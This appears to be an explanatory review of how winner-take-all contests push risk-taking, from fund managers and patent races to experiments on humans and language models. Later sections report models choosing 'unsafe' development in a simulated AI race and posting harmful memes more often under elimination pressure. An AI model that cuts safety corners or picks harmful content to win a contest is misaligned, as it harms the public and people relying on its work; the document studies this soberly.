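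This is better evidence that managers respond to incentives than the volatility-ratio test provides, because the comparison funds have no bonus to gamble for. The older claim that losing funds generally gamble in the second half of the year has much weaker support. The effect changes sign with the decade and the measure of risk, and the claim doesn't hold up well outside American funds. *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, found no evidence of it among global and international funds. In Britain, *Fund family tournament and performance consequences*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2014), found that winners raised their risk more than losers did when managers competed within the same company. Some recent work still starts from the older claim. One paper, described by Knowledge at Wharton, argues that lagging funds buy risky shares to catch up and push their prices too high.

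Fund companies increasingly hire outside advisers to choose investments, on contracts that reward success more steeply. *The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026) reports causal evidence that these convex contracts make outsourced funds' portfolio choices about twice as risky as those of in-house funds, and that the outsourced funds perform worse as a result. Fund companies can reduce the problem by putting the adviser's name on the fund, which puts the adviser's reputation at stake, or by hiring an adviser located nearby.

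## Do R&D races push firms towards riskier research?

Some risk-taking by rival laboratories is useful, because the public can use the best result and ignore the rest. By contrast, when a fund manager's gamble fails, her investors lose money, and another manager's success doesn't make up for their loss. Economists have disagreed since at least 1980 about whether patent races produce too much risk-taking or too little.

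A patent race is close to a pure winner-take-all tournament, because second place earns little. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argued that rewards take roughly this form even without patents. The first firm to develop a product often keeps most of the profit, and scientific credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. They quote Peter Medawar, who thought that Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found the structure of DNA very soon if Watson and Crick had not. Being first therefore mattered much more to Watson and Crick than to everyone else.

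### Three firms and one patent

Suppose three firms race for a patent. Each can follow an established line of research that takes 10 years for certain, or a new line that is equally likely to take 5 or 17 years. The new line is riskier and, at 11 years on average, slower. The finishing times of firms on the new line are independent, and firms that tie for first are equally likely to get the patent. The table gives one firm's chance of winning.

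| What the two rivals choose | Firm takes the established line | Firm takes the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the established line | 33% | 50% |
| One takes each line | 25% | 37.5% |
| Both take the new line | 25% | 33% |

Each of the three firms does better by choosing the new line of research, whatever the others do, so all three choose it and each still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

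The public cares about when the first discovery arrives. If all three firms gamble, at least one of them finishes in 5 years with probability 7/8, and otherwise everyone waits 17 years, so the average wait is

7/8 × 5 + 1/8 × 17 = 6.5 years.

If only two firms gamble, the discovery takes 5 years with probability 3/4 and 10 years otherwise, an average of 6.25 years. The third gambler delays it by three months on average, because no firm is left on the established line in case the new one goes badly. The wait would be 10 years if no firm gambled and would average 7.5 if one did. The race therefore shortens the wait by pushing firms towards riskier research, but one more firm gambles than would minimise it.

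A race can also deter firms from a gamble that would speed up discovery. Suppose instead that the new line takes 1 year with probability 30% and 17 years otherwise. A firm that gambled alone would win 30% of the time, less than the 33% it gets by staying with the others, so all three take the established line and the discovery takes 10 years. If two gambled, it would take 5.4 years on average. A fourth firm would restore the incentive to gamble, because each firm's chance of winning if all took the established line would then be only 25%.

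The firms ignore this long shot because the patent in the example is worth the same whenever they win it. If the patent were instead worth $1 million for each year the discovery came before year 20, a firm that gambled alone would earn an average of $5.7 million (30% of $19 million), compared with $3.3 million if it did not gamble. Two firms would then gamble and the third would not, which is also the best arrangement for the public.

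### Too safe or too risky?

Theorists reached different conclusions depending on their assumptions. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that a market may do research too fast and with too little risk. But Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, showed that in a winner-take-all patent race with symmetrically distributed invention times, the market's research is at least as risky as is best for society.

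Firms would not neglect a socially useful gamble if it were symmetric. If the new line were equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, a firm's chances of winning would be exactly those in the table, and all three firms would gamble. The third gambler would do no harm, because the average wait would be 6.25 years whether two or three firms gambled. The 30% gamble can be good for the public and bad for the firm because it is lopsided, failing more than twice as often as it succeeds.

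Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, showed in a model that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk that is best for society depends on the skewness of discovery dates and on how much the people involved dislike risk. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, found that the market takes too little risk in a simple contest model of product innovation. He noted that this agreed with conventional wisdom but contradicted much of the earlier theory.

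Dasgupta and Maskin tried to isolate one cause of the problem. In their model, two risk-neutral firms each choose a project, and the winner collects the full value of its invention to society. Private and public interests then differ only because each firm cares who wins.

In their example, a firm competes with a rival whose project is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5. The firm can choose an identical project or one spread evenly between 3 and 6, which has the same average. It wins half the time either way. The figures below show what each side gains if the winner earns an amount equal to its project's quality.

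| Firm's project | Firm earns on average | Rival earns on average | Value of the better invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 5 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 4.89 |

The wider project raises the value of the better invention by 0.22 and the firm's own earnings by 0.28. The other 0.06 comes from the rival, which now sometimes loses with a quality near 5 and sometimes wins with a quality near 4. The rival earns less overall because a win near 5 is worth more than a win near 4. If the wider project cost an extra 0.25, the firm would choose it and society would be slightly worse off.

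Dasgupta and Maskin proved that firms take too much risk whenever high-quality results are common enough. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a result of quality *x*, their condition is

1 + *x* *f*′(*x*) / *f*(*x*) > 0,

which means that the density may fall as quality rises, but not faster than 1/*x*. A bell curve fails this test in its upper tail, and their proof then gives no answer. They described the cases it covers as a large class, but ordinary bell-curve results are not among them.

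They also found that the firms spend too much on research, for much the same reason. If one firm has already invested heavily and will probably do very well, the public gains little from a rival investing heavily too, but the rival may still gain a good deal by improving its own chance of coming first.

### Research that is too similar

Firms can also choose how similar their projects are. Suppose two laboratories follow the same line of research, which succeeds half the time. They succeed or fail together, so each has a 25% chance of the prize. A second, independent line succeeds 30% of the time. A laboratory that switches to it wins if it succeeds and the other fails, and has an even chance if both succeed, which gives it a 22.5% chance overall. It therefore stays with the first line. The public would prefer it to switch, because the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds would rise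 from 50% to 65%.

Most of the gain from moving would go to the laboratory left behind, whose chance would rise from 25% to 42.5%. Dasgupta and Maskin found the same bias in two versions of their model and concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" The bias arises only when trying something different has a disadvantage, such as a higher cost or a lower chance of success. If the second line were as good as the first, the laboratories would choose different lines without encouragement. In Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's model, neither the firms nor society had any preference for correlation for its own sake.

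*The road not taken*, a more recent theoretical study, finds that in a large class of models the market always invests too little in the variety of approaches to making an existing product more cheaply. It recommends subsidising projects with high development costs and high potential payoffs. In this setting, each project in a race can be risky while the more expensive and unusual ideas still go untried.

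How risky firms' projects are and how similar they are also influence each other. In Gerlach, Rønde and Stahl's *Project Choice and Risk in R&D* (2005), two firms each choose a target market and either a safe or a risky technology. They either both target the most attractive market, with at least one using the risky technology, or target separate niches and both use the safe one. Sharing a market is presumably easier when the rival may well fail.

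### Dead ends and the cost of entry

Secrecy can make firms in a race more cautious. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safe but less valuable one. A firm that succeeds takes out a patent, so its rival finds out. A firm that reaches a dead end switches lines without telling its rival, because it gains if the rival wastes time there.

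The rival therefore has to work out what silence means. Suppose the risky line has an even chance of being good, and each firm has a 40% chance of getting a result within the first year. If the line is good, the other firm stays silent through that year with probability 60%. If it is a dead end, the other firm stays silent for certain. After a silent year, a firm that has found nothing itself should lower its estimate that the line is good to

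(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%.

If success is worth 100 on the risky line and 40 on the safe line, the risky line looked better at the start but now looks worse, so the firm may abandon a line that would have worked. If both firms reported their dead ends, silence would mean only that neither firm had finished, and the estimate would stay at 50%.

Akcigit and Liu identified two kinds of waste. Some firms keep working on a line of research that their rival knows is useless, and others leave a good line too early. When firms leave too early, the less productive one always leaves first. The model makes simplifying assumptions, including that a firm can't return to a line it has left. Akcigit and Liu proposed paying firms to report dead ends promptly, which patents don't reward.

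New firms may have a reason to take more risk than established ones. Suppose a start-up must pay 10 to enter the market, but only if its project works. A project that succeeds 80% of the time and earns 50 is worth 32 after the entry cost. One that succeeds 40% of the time and earns 100 is worth 36, because the start-up pays to enter half as often. To an established firm that pays nothing to enter, both are worth 40. *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Norbäck and colleagues, 2012) makes this argument and reports support for its model's predictions in Swedish patent citations. The paper still predicts that entrepreneurs will be too cautious from society's point of view when products are fairly similar, because part of what a start-up earns from a modest improvement is business taken from existing firms. This makes safe projects worth more to the start-up than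 to society.

### Scientists competing for prizes

Scientists also compete for a limited number of jobs, prizes and pages in famous journals. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, modelled how this competition affects scientists' choice of projects. Each scientist picks a project by its probability *p* of success. Projects with a lower *p* produce more valuable results if they succeed, and failed projects are worth nothing. The *K* most valuable results among *N* scientists win equal prizes. If fewer than *K* projects succeed, the remaining prizes go unawarded.

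Take two scientists and one prize. As in Fang and colleagues' model, no single choice is stable, because either scientist could edge past the other with a very slightly riskier project. In equilibrium the choices spread over a range in which every *p* wins equally often:

*p* × [1 − ψ(*p*)] = *w*,

where ψ(*p*) is the probability that the rival succeeds with a riskier project and *w* is each scientist's chance of winning. Solving this gives *w* = √2 − 1, or about 41%. The riskiest project that anyone attempts also has a 41% chance of success, and half of all choices have less than a 54% chance. Both scientists fail 17% of the time. Had they both taken certain projects, each would have won half the time.

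Gross and Bergstrom interpret the spread as the result of small private differences between scientists, such as how much each would enjoy making a particular discovery, since scientists don't choose their research by lottery.

When many scientists (*N*) compete for many prizes (*K*), everyone settles on a probability of success close to *K*/*N*. If there are prizes for a quarter of the field, everyone takes projects that succeed about a quarter of the time, so there are about as many successes as prizes. A safer project would succeed more often but rank below all of those successes. Even mild competition has a noticeable effect in small fields. When there are prizes for all but one scientist, most still choose projects with a probability of success below *K*/*N*.

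Only the ranking of successful projects matters in this model, so scientists would accept the same chance of failure for a slightly better paper as for a major breakthrough. The model shows that competition encourages risk, but not that the extra risk is worth taking.

Scientists may also be able to stay out of the contest. Suppose an author gains 1 from publishing in an ordinary journal, which is open to any successful study, and something extra from publishing in an elite journal, which has room for a quarter of the field's studies. The model gives these results for a very large field.

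| Extra value of the elite journal | Scientists who compete for it | Chance that a competitor's project succeeds | Share of all projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The elite journal publishes the same number of papers in every row. A bigger prize attracts more entrants, who have to take more risk to beat one another. The ordinary journal loses the safe studies that these entrants would otherwise have done. The cautious scientists in the first two rows do as well on average as those who compete, because a guaranteed 1 is worth as much as a 50% chance of 2 or a 33% chance of 3.

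Gross and Bergstrom drew on older solutions for two rivals of unequal skill, in which the more skilled one takes the riskier projects. In their model of scientists, a project that succeeds half the time for the stronger scientist succeeds only a quarter of the time for the weaker one. In Hvide and Kristiansen's selection contests, the less able contestants gambled because gambles succeeded nearly as often for them as for the able.

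The model also predicts disputes within laboratories. A junior researcher competing with nine others for three jobs should want much riskier projects than an assistant professor in a group of ten where nine will be promoted, and the two may be working on the same paper. Risk-taking falls when judges find it harder to tell a great result from a good one. If they couldn't tell at all, everyone would choose the safest project available. Agents competing for a client who can't properly assess their answers should likewise take less risk.

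### Students who wouldn't gamble

These models assume that people notice when a prize rewards risk. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Risk of Caution* with 191 master's students in business and finance at the University of California, San Diego. Each student played the head of a company's research division and chose among hypothetical projects that seven imaginary reviewers had rated from 1 to 5.

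The computer drew each project's result from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as its ratings, so projects that divided the reviewers had more variable results. It then added up the results of each student's chosen projects. The top 10% in each session received $100 and the top 25% received $25, plus $15 for taking part. Since far fewer than half won, students had good reason to prefer variance. A student whose total had the same mean as everyone else's but a 50% larger standard deviation would have had about a 20% chance of the $100 prize, instead of 10%.

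Most students instead avoided risk. When two options had the same average rating, they picked the one with lower variance 75% of the time. In the first experiment, students ranked sets of four projects. Raising a project's variance from 0.45 to 1.79, with the same average rating, reduced its chance of being picked from 36% to 31%. In the second experiment, the screen also showed the variance as a number, which should have helped students win by making the risk easier to see. But the drop grew to 9 percentage points, and many students chose a mediocre project that reviewers agreed on over a better one that divided them.

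In the third experiment, students built portfolios within budgets of $12 million to $19 million. They were about twice as reluctant to choose high-variance projects with the smaller budgets as with the larger ones. Carson and colleagues noted that this could be partly because students with more to spend ran out of low-variance projects to buy.

Students who liked risk in general (about 12% of the sample) were less averse to variance than the others, as were the 37% who had worked in research and development. Students who had taken more finance classes were more averse to it. The quarter of students who chose the most variance were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter who chose the least. Carson and colleagues concluded that a firm wanting breakthroughs should consider the risk preferences of the people it puts in charge of research, as well as their pay.

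The experiment had no group of students on ordinary pay, so it can't show whether the tournament prizes made students bolder, only that the prizes didn't make most students prefer variance. Each choice was also one of 28 that counted towards a student's total, so it barely affected the chance of a prize, and some students may have taken disagreement among experts as a bad sign. Fang and colleagues' students, who saw one another's results after every round, did respond to steeper prizes, though less than predicted. Together, the two experiments suggest that people respond to such prizes more weakly than the models predict, and perhaps hardly at all when it is hard to see how risk affects the chance of winning.

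### Software, logos and proteins

Studies of real contests measure results more often than the risks people chose. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used data on 9,661 software contests to study the effect of adding competitors. Extra rivals reduced everyone's incentive to work hard but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The first effect was stronger on well-understood problems and the second on highly uncertain ones, so sponsors with uncertain problems gained from a larger field. This doesn't show that contestants took more risks, because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few even if nobody changes how they work.

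Daniel Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, came closer to measuring what contestants chose. He studied commercial logo competitions, in which designers can submit several designs, and used the content of each design to measure its originality. Some competition led designers to try new ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but heavy competition led them to stop submitting. New ideas are risky because the designer doesn't yet know what the client will think of them. The result suggests that competition can encourage risk-taking up to the point where contestants no longer think it worth competing.

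Racing to publish may lead scientists to rush their work rather than choose riskier projects. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which supports the view that competition caused the rush.

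Poor quality isn't the same as variance, but the two are related, as fast skiing and missed shots were for biathletes. A laboratory that finishes sooner by checking less is more likely to come first and more likely to be wrong, and similar concerns apply to races to build AI. The harm from a mistake may also fall on whoever relies on the result later, which gives the winner less reason to avoid it. In the three-firm race, by contrast, a firm whose gamble failed only finished late. Patent races may therefore be a poor guide to contests where people gain speed by taking less care.

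## How do people and language models behave in simulated races?

Developers racing to build AI can move faster by taking less care, for example by testing less. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that in formal models such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even when it makes harm more likely. More recent models, including Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), examine how uncertainty, information and competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

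A small example shows how the number of competitors can matter. Suppose *N* teams race for one prize, and each either takes full care or cuts corners. A team that cuts corners always finishes ahead of the careful ones, but with probability *d* its system then fails and nobody gets the prize. If every team takes care, each wins with probability 1/*N*. A team that cuts corners alone keeps the prize with probability 1 − *d*, so it gains if

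1 − *d* > 1/*N*.

With two teams, it pays to cut corners if the chance of failure is below 50%. With ten teams, it pays up to 90%.

This is the condition for the lone gambler among safe firms, with 1 − *d* in place of *p*. But in that contest, a safe firm won the prize when a gamble failed. Here the careful teams have already lost by the time the winner's system fails, so they get nothing once a single rival cuts corners. If all the others cut corners, the last team does better by joining them at any *d* below 100%. A failure that also hurt the losing teams might stop a team from being the first to cut corners. But it would give no team a reason to stop once the others had started, because one careful team can't prevent the failure.

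### A race for 100 points

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race of this kind on pairs of people recruited online, asking each person to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Each then saw the other's choice.

In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

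Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, which made a player lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a winner or a tied player faced this risk, and the loser kept the points from the rounds. The table gives one player's average earnings when both players make the same choice in every round.

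| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Since most of the money is in the prize, a narrow lead is worth a great deal. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds puts a player half a step ahead and wins the whole 100. Even at the 90% cap, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Always playing safe is therefore never stable in this game, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out. At the 90% cap, a player can even earn more by losing than by tying. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who chooses safe once and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 points without any risk,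 while tying would earn 7.

### Caps, copying and falling behind

Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and a player's attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the main sample of 338 participants, players chose unsafe about 56% of the time at both caps. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict how they played, whereas the biathletes' descriptions of their own taste for risk did predict how fast they skied.

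Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Players with that cap chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the higher caps is barely statistically significant. A figure caption in the paper says the opposite, but the averages show more unsafe play at 10%. The comparison is also weaker because the players at the 10% cap were recruited separately. About 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% cap, and the difference in unsafe play was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

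The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.3 times higher, which would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 70%. People in Eriksen and Kvaløy's contests similarly took more risk after seeing the last winner do so. The link between rivals' choices may be weaker, though. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

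The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After rounds in which both players chose safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe next. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis includes each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it doesn't. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Some of this may be because unsafe choices move a player into the lead, so players prone to unsafe play tend to be ahead. That could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind.

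The researchers also modelled a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. Always playing unsafe took over at the 10% cap. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy the rival. In the version that best fits the human data, a player comparing two strategies switches to one that earns 50 points more only about 62% of the time, so earnings have a fairly weak influence on what people do.

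Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary it. Every pair competed for the same prize of 100 under the same rule, and only the cap changed. The study therefore can't show whether a winner-take-all prize causes more unsafe play than a more equal one.

We can estimate from the rules how such a test might come out. If the players instead divided the 100 points in proportion to their steps, with the other rules unchanged, a player at the 60% cap who chose unsafe once in nine rounds against a safe rival would earn about 58 points on average, compared with 59 from always playing safe. Under the actual prize, the same single choice raises earnings from 59 to about 103.

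### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with each model running both companies. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%.

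Some models responded to the cap much more than people did. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, with 20 players for each model at each cap. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
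| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. Two identical players who had to pick one action and stick to it would earn the most that way. Its average of 33% therefore combines very different behaviour at different caps, whereas GPT-5 nano, which averaged 17%, was cautious at every cap.

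People varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 sequences of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5 nano's games. GPT-5.4 nano's overall rate was close to that of people, but the rival's last move was the weakest of five predictors of the model's next choice, whereas it was the strongest predictor for people.

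Other races had three to five players, and some prompts included a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The direction of position's effect on GPT-5 nano depended on this description, or persona. Its rates of unsafe choices are below, where "last" means strictly behind everyone else.

| Persona | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
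| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Bold | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

Without a persona, or with a cautious one, the model took more risk when it was behind, as intuition predicts. With a moderate or bold persona, the leaders took more risk. Pham and colleagues think selection may explain the reversal. If one agent plays unsafe 80% of the time and another 20%, both regardless of position, the first will usually lead, so leaders will look bolder even though being ahead doesn't change how either agent plays. GPT-5.4 nano showed no such reversal. It played unsafe about 85% of the time without a persona, under 4% with a cautious one and over 99% with a bold one, almost regardless of rank.

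Across the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A deployer could therefore make the same model cautious or aggressive by changing one sentence. The number of rivals had no such clear effect. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Theory predicts more risk with more players, but this is a poor test of it because adding players also changed the payoffs from each round and the length of the prompt.

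Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model playing the game understands it, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race from its history only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

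Its choices also changed when the prompt changed but the rules stayed the same. It played unsafe 52% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 61% when the researchers added a card showing the consequences of each action. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q. The background story in the prompt affected the model's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did. The seven models in the main comparison, especially the larger ones, may understand the game much better, but the study did not give them the same test.

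### Poker without a prize for rank

Poker can show how much risk models take without anyone asking them to win a race. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em at six-player tables. Each player normally started with 1,000 chips, and two had to post forced bets, called blinds, before each hand. The researchers measured how often a model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

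When all six players at a table were copies of one model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered roughly 18% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands, and the gaps between models were larger than the variation from session to session. Four of the six played much the same way when different models shared a table, but GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini, the most cautious model, became more cautious.

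Most models entered fewer hands when Rong and colleagues increased the blinds, so that each hand took more chips to play. Most also became more cautious when one player started with 500 or 100 chips and the others with the usual 1,000. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less often when it had the fewest chips, and Gemini hardly changed.

This only appears to contradict the idea that contestants who are behind should gamble, because the case for bold play assumes the player has to reach a target, at bad odds or before a deadline. These models had no target and no prize for finishing with the most chips. They were told only to make a legal move that took account of factors such as the pot size and each player's remaining chips. A model that was cautious here may still gamble when only first place wins a prize.

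GPT-5.4, the most aggressive model, also won the most hands at the mixed tables, taking 31% compared with 19% for Claude and 8% for Gemini. It may not have won the most chips, however. Its average win was 130 chips, smaller than Claude's 168 or Gemini's 163, and Rong and colleagues do not report how much the models lost in other hands. In every 100 hands, GPT-5.4 entered about 53 and won about 31, for winnings of roughly 4,000 chips. It therefore lost at least 22 or so of the hands it entered, and an average loss of about 180 chips in those would have cancelled its winnings. A contest that rewarded hands won would have favoured GPT-5.4, but one that rewarded chips might not have.

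### A market for memes

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a tournament. Its agents played investors in internet memes. In each round, an agent read about a real event, picked a meme and chose an online community to post it in. It earned "karma", a score based on readers' votes. Some of the memes were harmful, with slurs, fabricated claims or calls for violence. For about 70% of events, a harmful meme had the highest basic score when posted in a sympathetic community, but moderators removed such posts 30% of the time. The prompt included a warning that agents might lose harmful posts, but it did not include the scores.

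The harmful meme was thus a gamble with a high maximum payoff but a lower average one. All ten models chose it more often when told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. The average increase was about 15 percentage points, and GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. Sakib and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to the rule that eliminated agents, not to the reward or the threatening language. This resembles Waddell's finding that athletes close to elimination take more risks. The models chose the riskier strategy from the first round, so they were responding to the instructions rather than to accumulated losses. In a variant with three models, the agent advised a client instead of investing for itself, and harmful choices rose by another 9 points on average.

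In the tournament, ten agents competed at once and could see one another's karma. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, took the first three places, while the two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, took the last two. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harm and doing well, but the correlation calculated from their published final standings is about 0.88. The weakest performers were also fairly small models, which may have chosen badly in other ways. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how each agent would have done if its harmful picks had earned its own average result from good, harmless memes. Nine of the ten would have earned more.

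The result depends on the scoring, however. The researchers set the rewards so that harmful memes earned less on average than harmless ones for every event, and the tournament ranked agents by total karma. Adding up many rounds favours the option with the higher average. Suppose a harmless meme always earns 100, while a harmful one earns 130 with probability 70% and nothing otherwise, an average of 91. An agent that always posts harmful memes beats a harmless rival 70% of the time in a single round, but only about 24% of the time over 20 rounds.

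The agents that chose the most harm had the lowest risk-adjusted returns, which could reflect low average returns, widely varying returns or both. The harmful strategies may therefore also have been more erratic, but the tournament results don't establish this.

The agents chose harmful memes about equally often when they were above the median position (37.2%) and below it (37.8%), so there is no sign that they gambled because they were behind. They chose harmful memes in 63% of rounds after one of their posts was removed, compared with 35% of rounds after no removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter the agents. That may be true, but agents that often post harmful memes also have posts removed more often, so this comparison mixes the effect of a removal with differences between models.

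### What a prompted game can show

In all these experiments with models, researchers describe the contest to the agent in a prompt. This lets them replay the same situation many times and change one detail, which is almost impossible with firms. The results are fairly good evidence that models differ in how much risk they take under identical instructions. They also show that a sentence about risk or elimination can greatly change a model's behaviour.

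Simulated races provide much less evidence about why a model takes a risk. An agent gains nothing from 100 points, and a model may choose the unsafe option because of the payoffs, because of the word "race", or because it has miscounted the steps. Rewording the prompt while keeping the rules is one way to tell these causes apart, and Pham and colleagues' small model failed that check. A good result in a simulated market also depends on the rewards its designers chose, which is a reason to look at agents that trade in real or live-priced accounts.

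No deployer took part in these games. A firm that wants to come first may choose a bolder model, write a bolder prompt or let an agent run with less supervision. The experiments show what some of those choices might do, but not which ones a firm would make.

None of the studies tested the same agents under two prize schedules with the same total, as Fang and colleagues did with their students. The race game could be used for this, with one version that gives the winner the whole prize and another that divides it in proportion to steps. If a model played equally boldly in both, its boldness would reflect its usual style or its prompt rather than the prize.

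## Can a satisficing agent win a contest?

A satisficing agent can take wild gambles if its target is high enough, though people often picture it as cautious. Its aim doesn't determine how widely its results vary.

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. He argued that people rarely know all their options, let alone compare them, so they look until they find one that is good enough and then stop. Someone selling a house might set a price and take the first offer above it. The standard can rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't.

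Simon's seller knows each offer before accepting it. In 1963 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper considered the case where results are uncertain. Their satisficer chooses the action most likely to reach the target. It therefore maximises a probability, but ignores how far a result lands above or below the target.

### Two agents and a target

Suppose a firm can use agent A, whose scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, or agent B, whose scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 40. Both agents' scores follow a bell curve. A firm that wants the highest expected score picks A. The table gives each agent's chance of reaching various targets.

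| Target | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98% | 60% |
| 90 | 84% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 110 | 16% | 31% |
| 120 | 2% | 23% |
| 150 | almost 0% | 7% |

A satisficer with a target of 90 picks A, and one with a target of 120 picks B. In general, an agent with mean μ and standard deviation σ reaches a target *t* with probability

Φ((μ − *t*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. When the target is above the mean, the number in brackets is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero and so raises the probability. The two agents are equally good at a target of about 103, which each reaches 37% of the time. Bold play in the betting problem also follows from a fixed target, although there the odds decide whether it is the best method.

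In a tournament, the score to beat is the best rival's. Against one rival that uses agent A, a firm wins 50% of the time with A and 40% with B. Against two such rivals, it wins 33% of the time with A and 35% with B, and against nine, 10% and 27%. A satisficing agent chooses A if its target is a score the client would accept, say 90, and it then usually loses in a large field. It chooses B if its target is the likely winning score.

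The firm has to guess the best rival's score, and the guess matters most near 103. A firm that expects the best rival to score 110 picks B. If the best rival then scores only 95, B beats it 45% of the time, while A would have beaten it 69% of the time.

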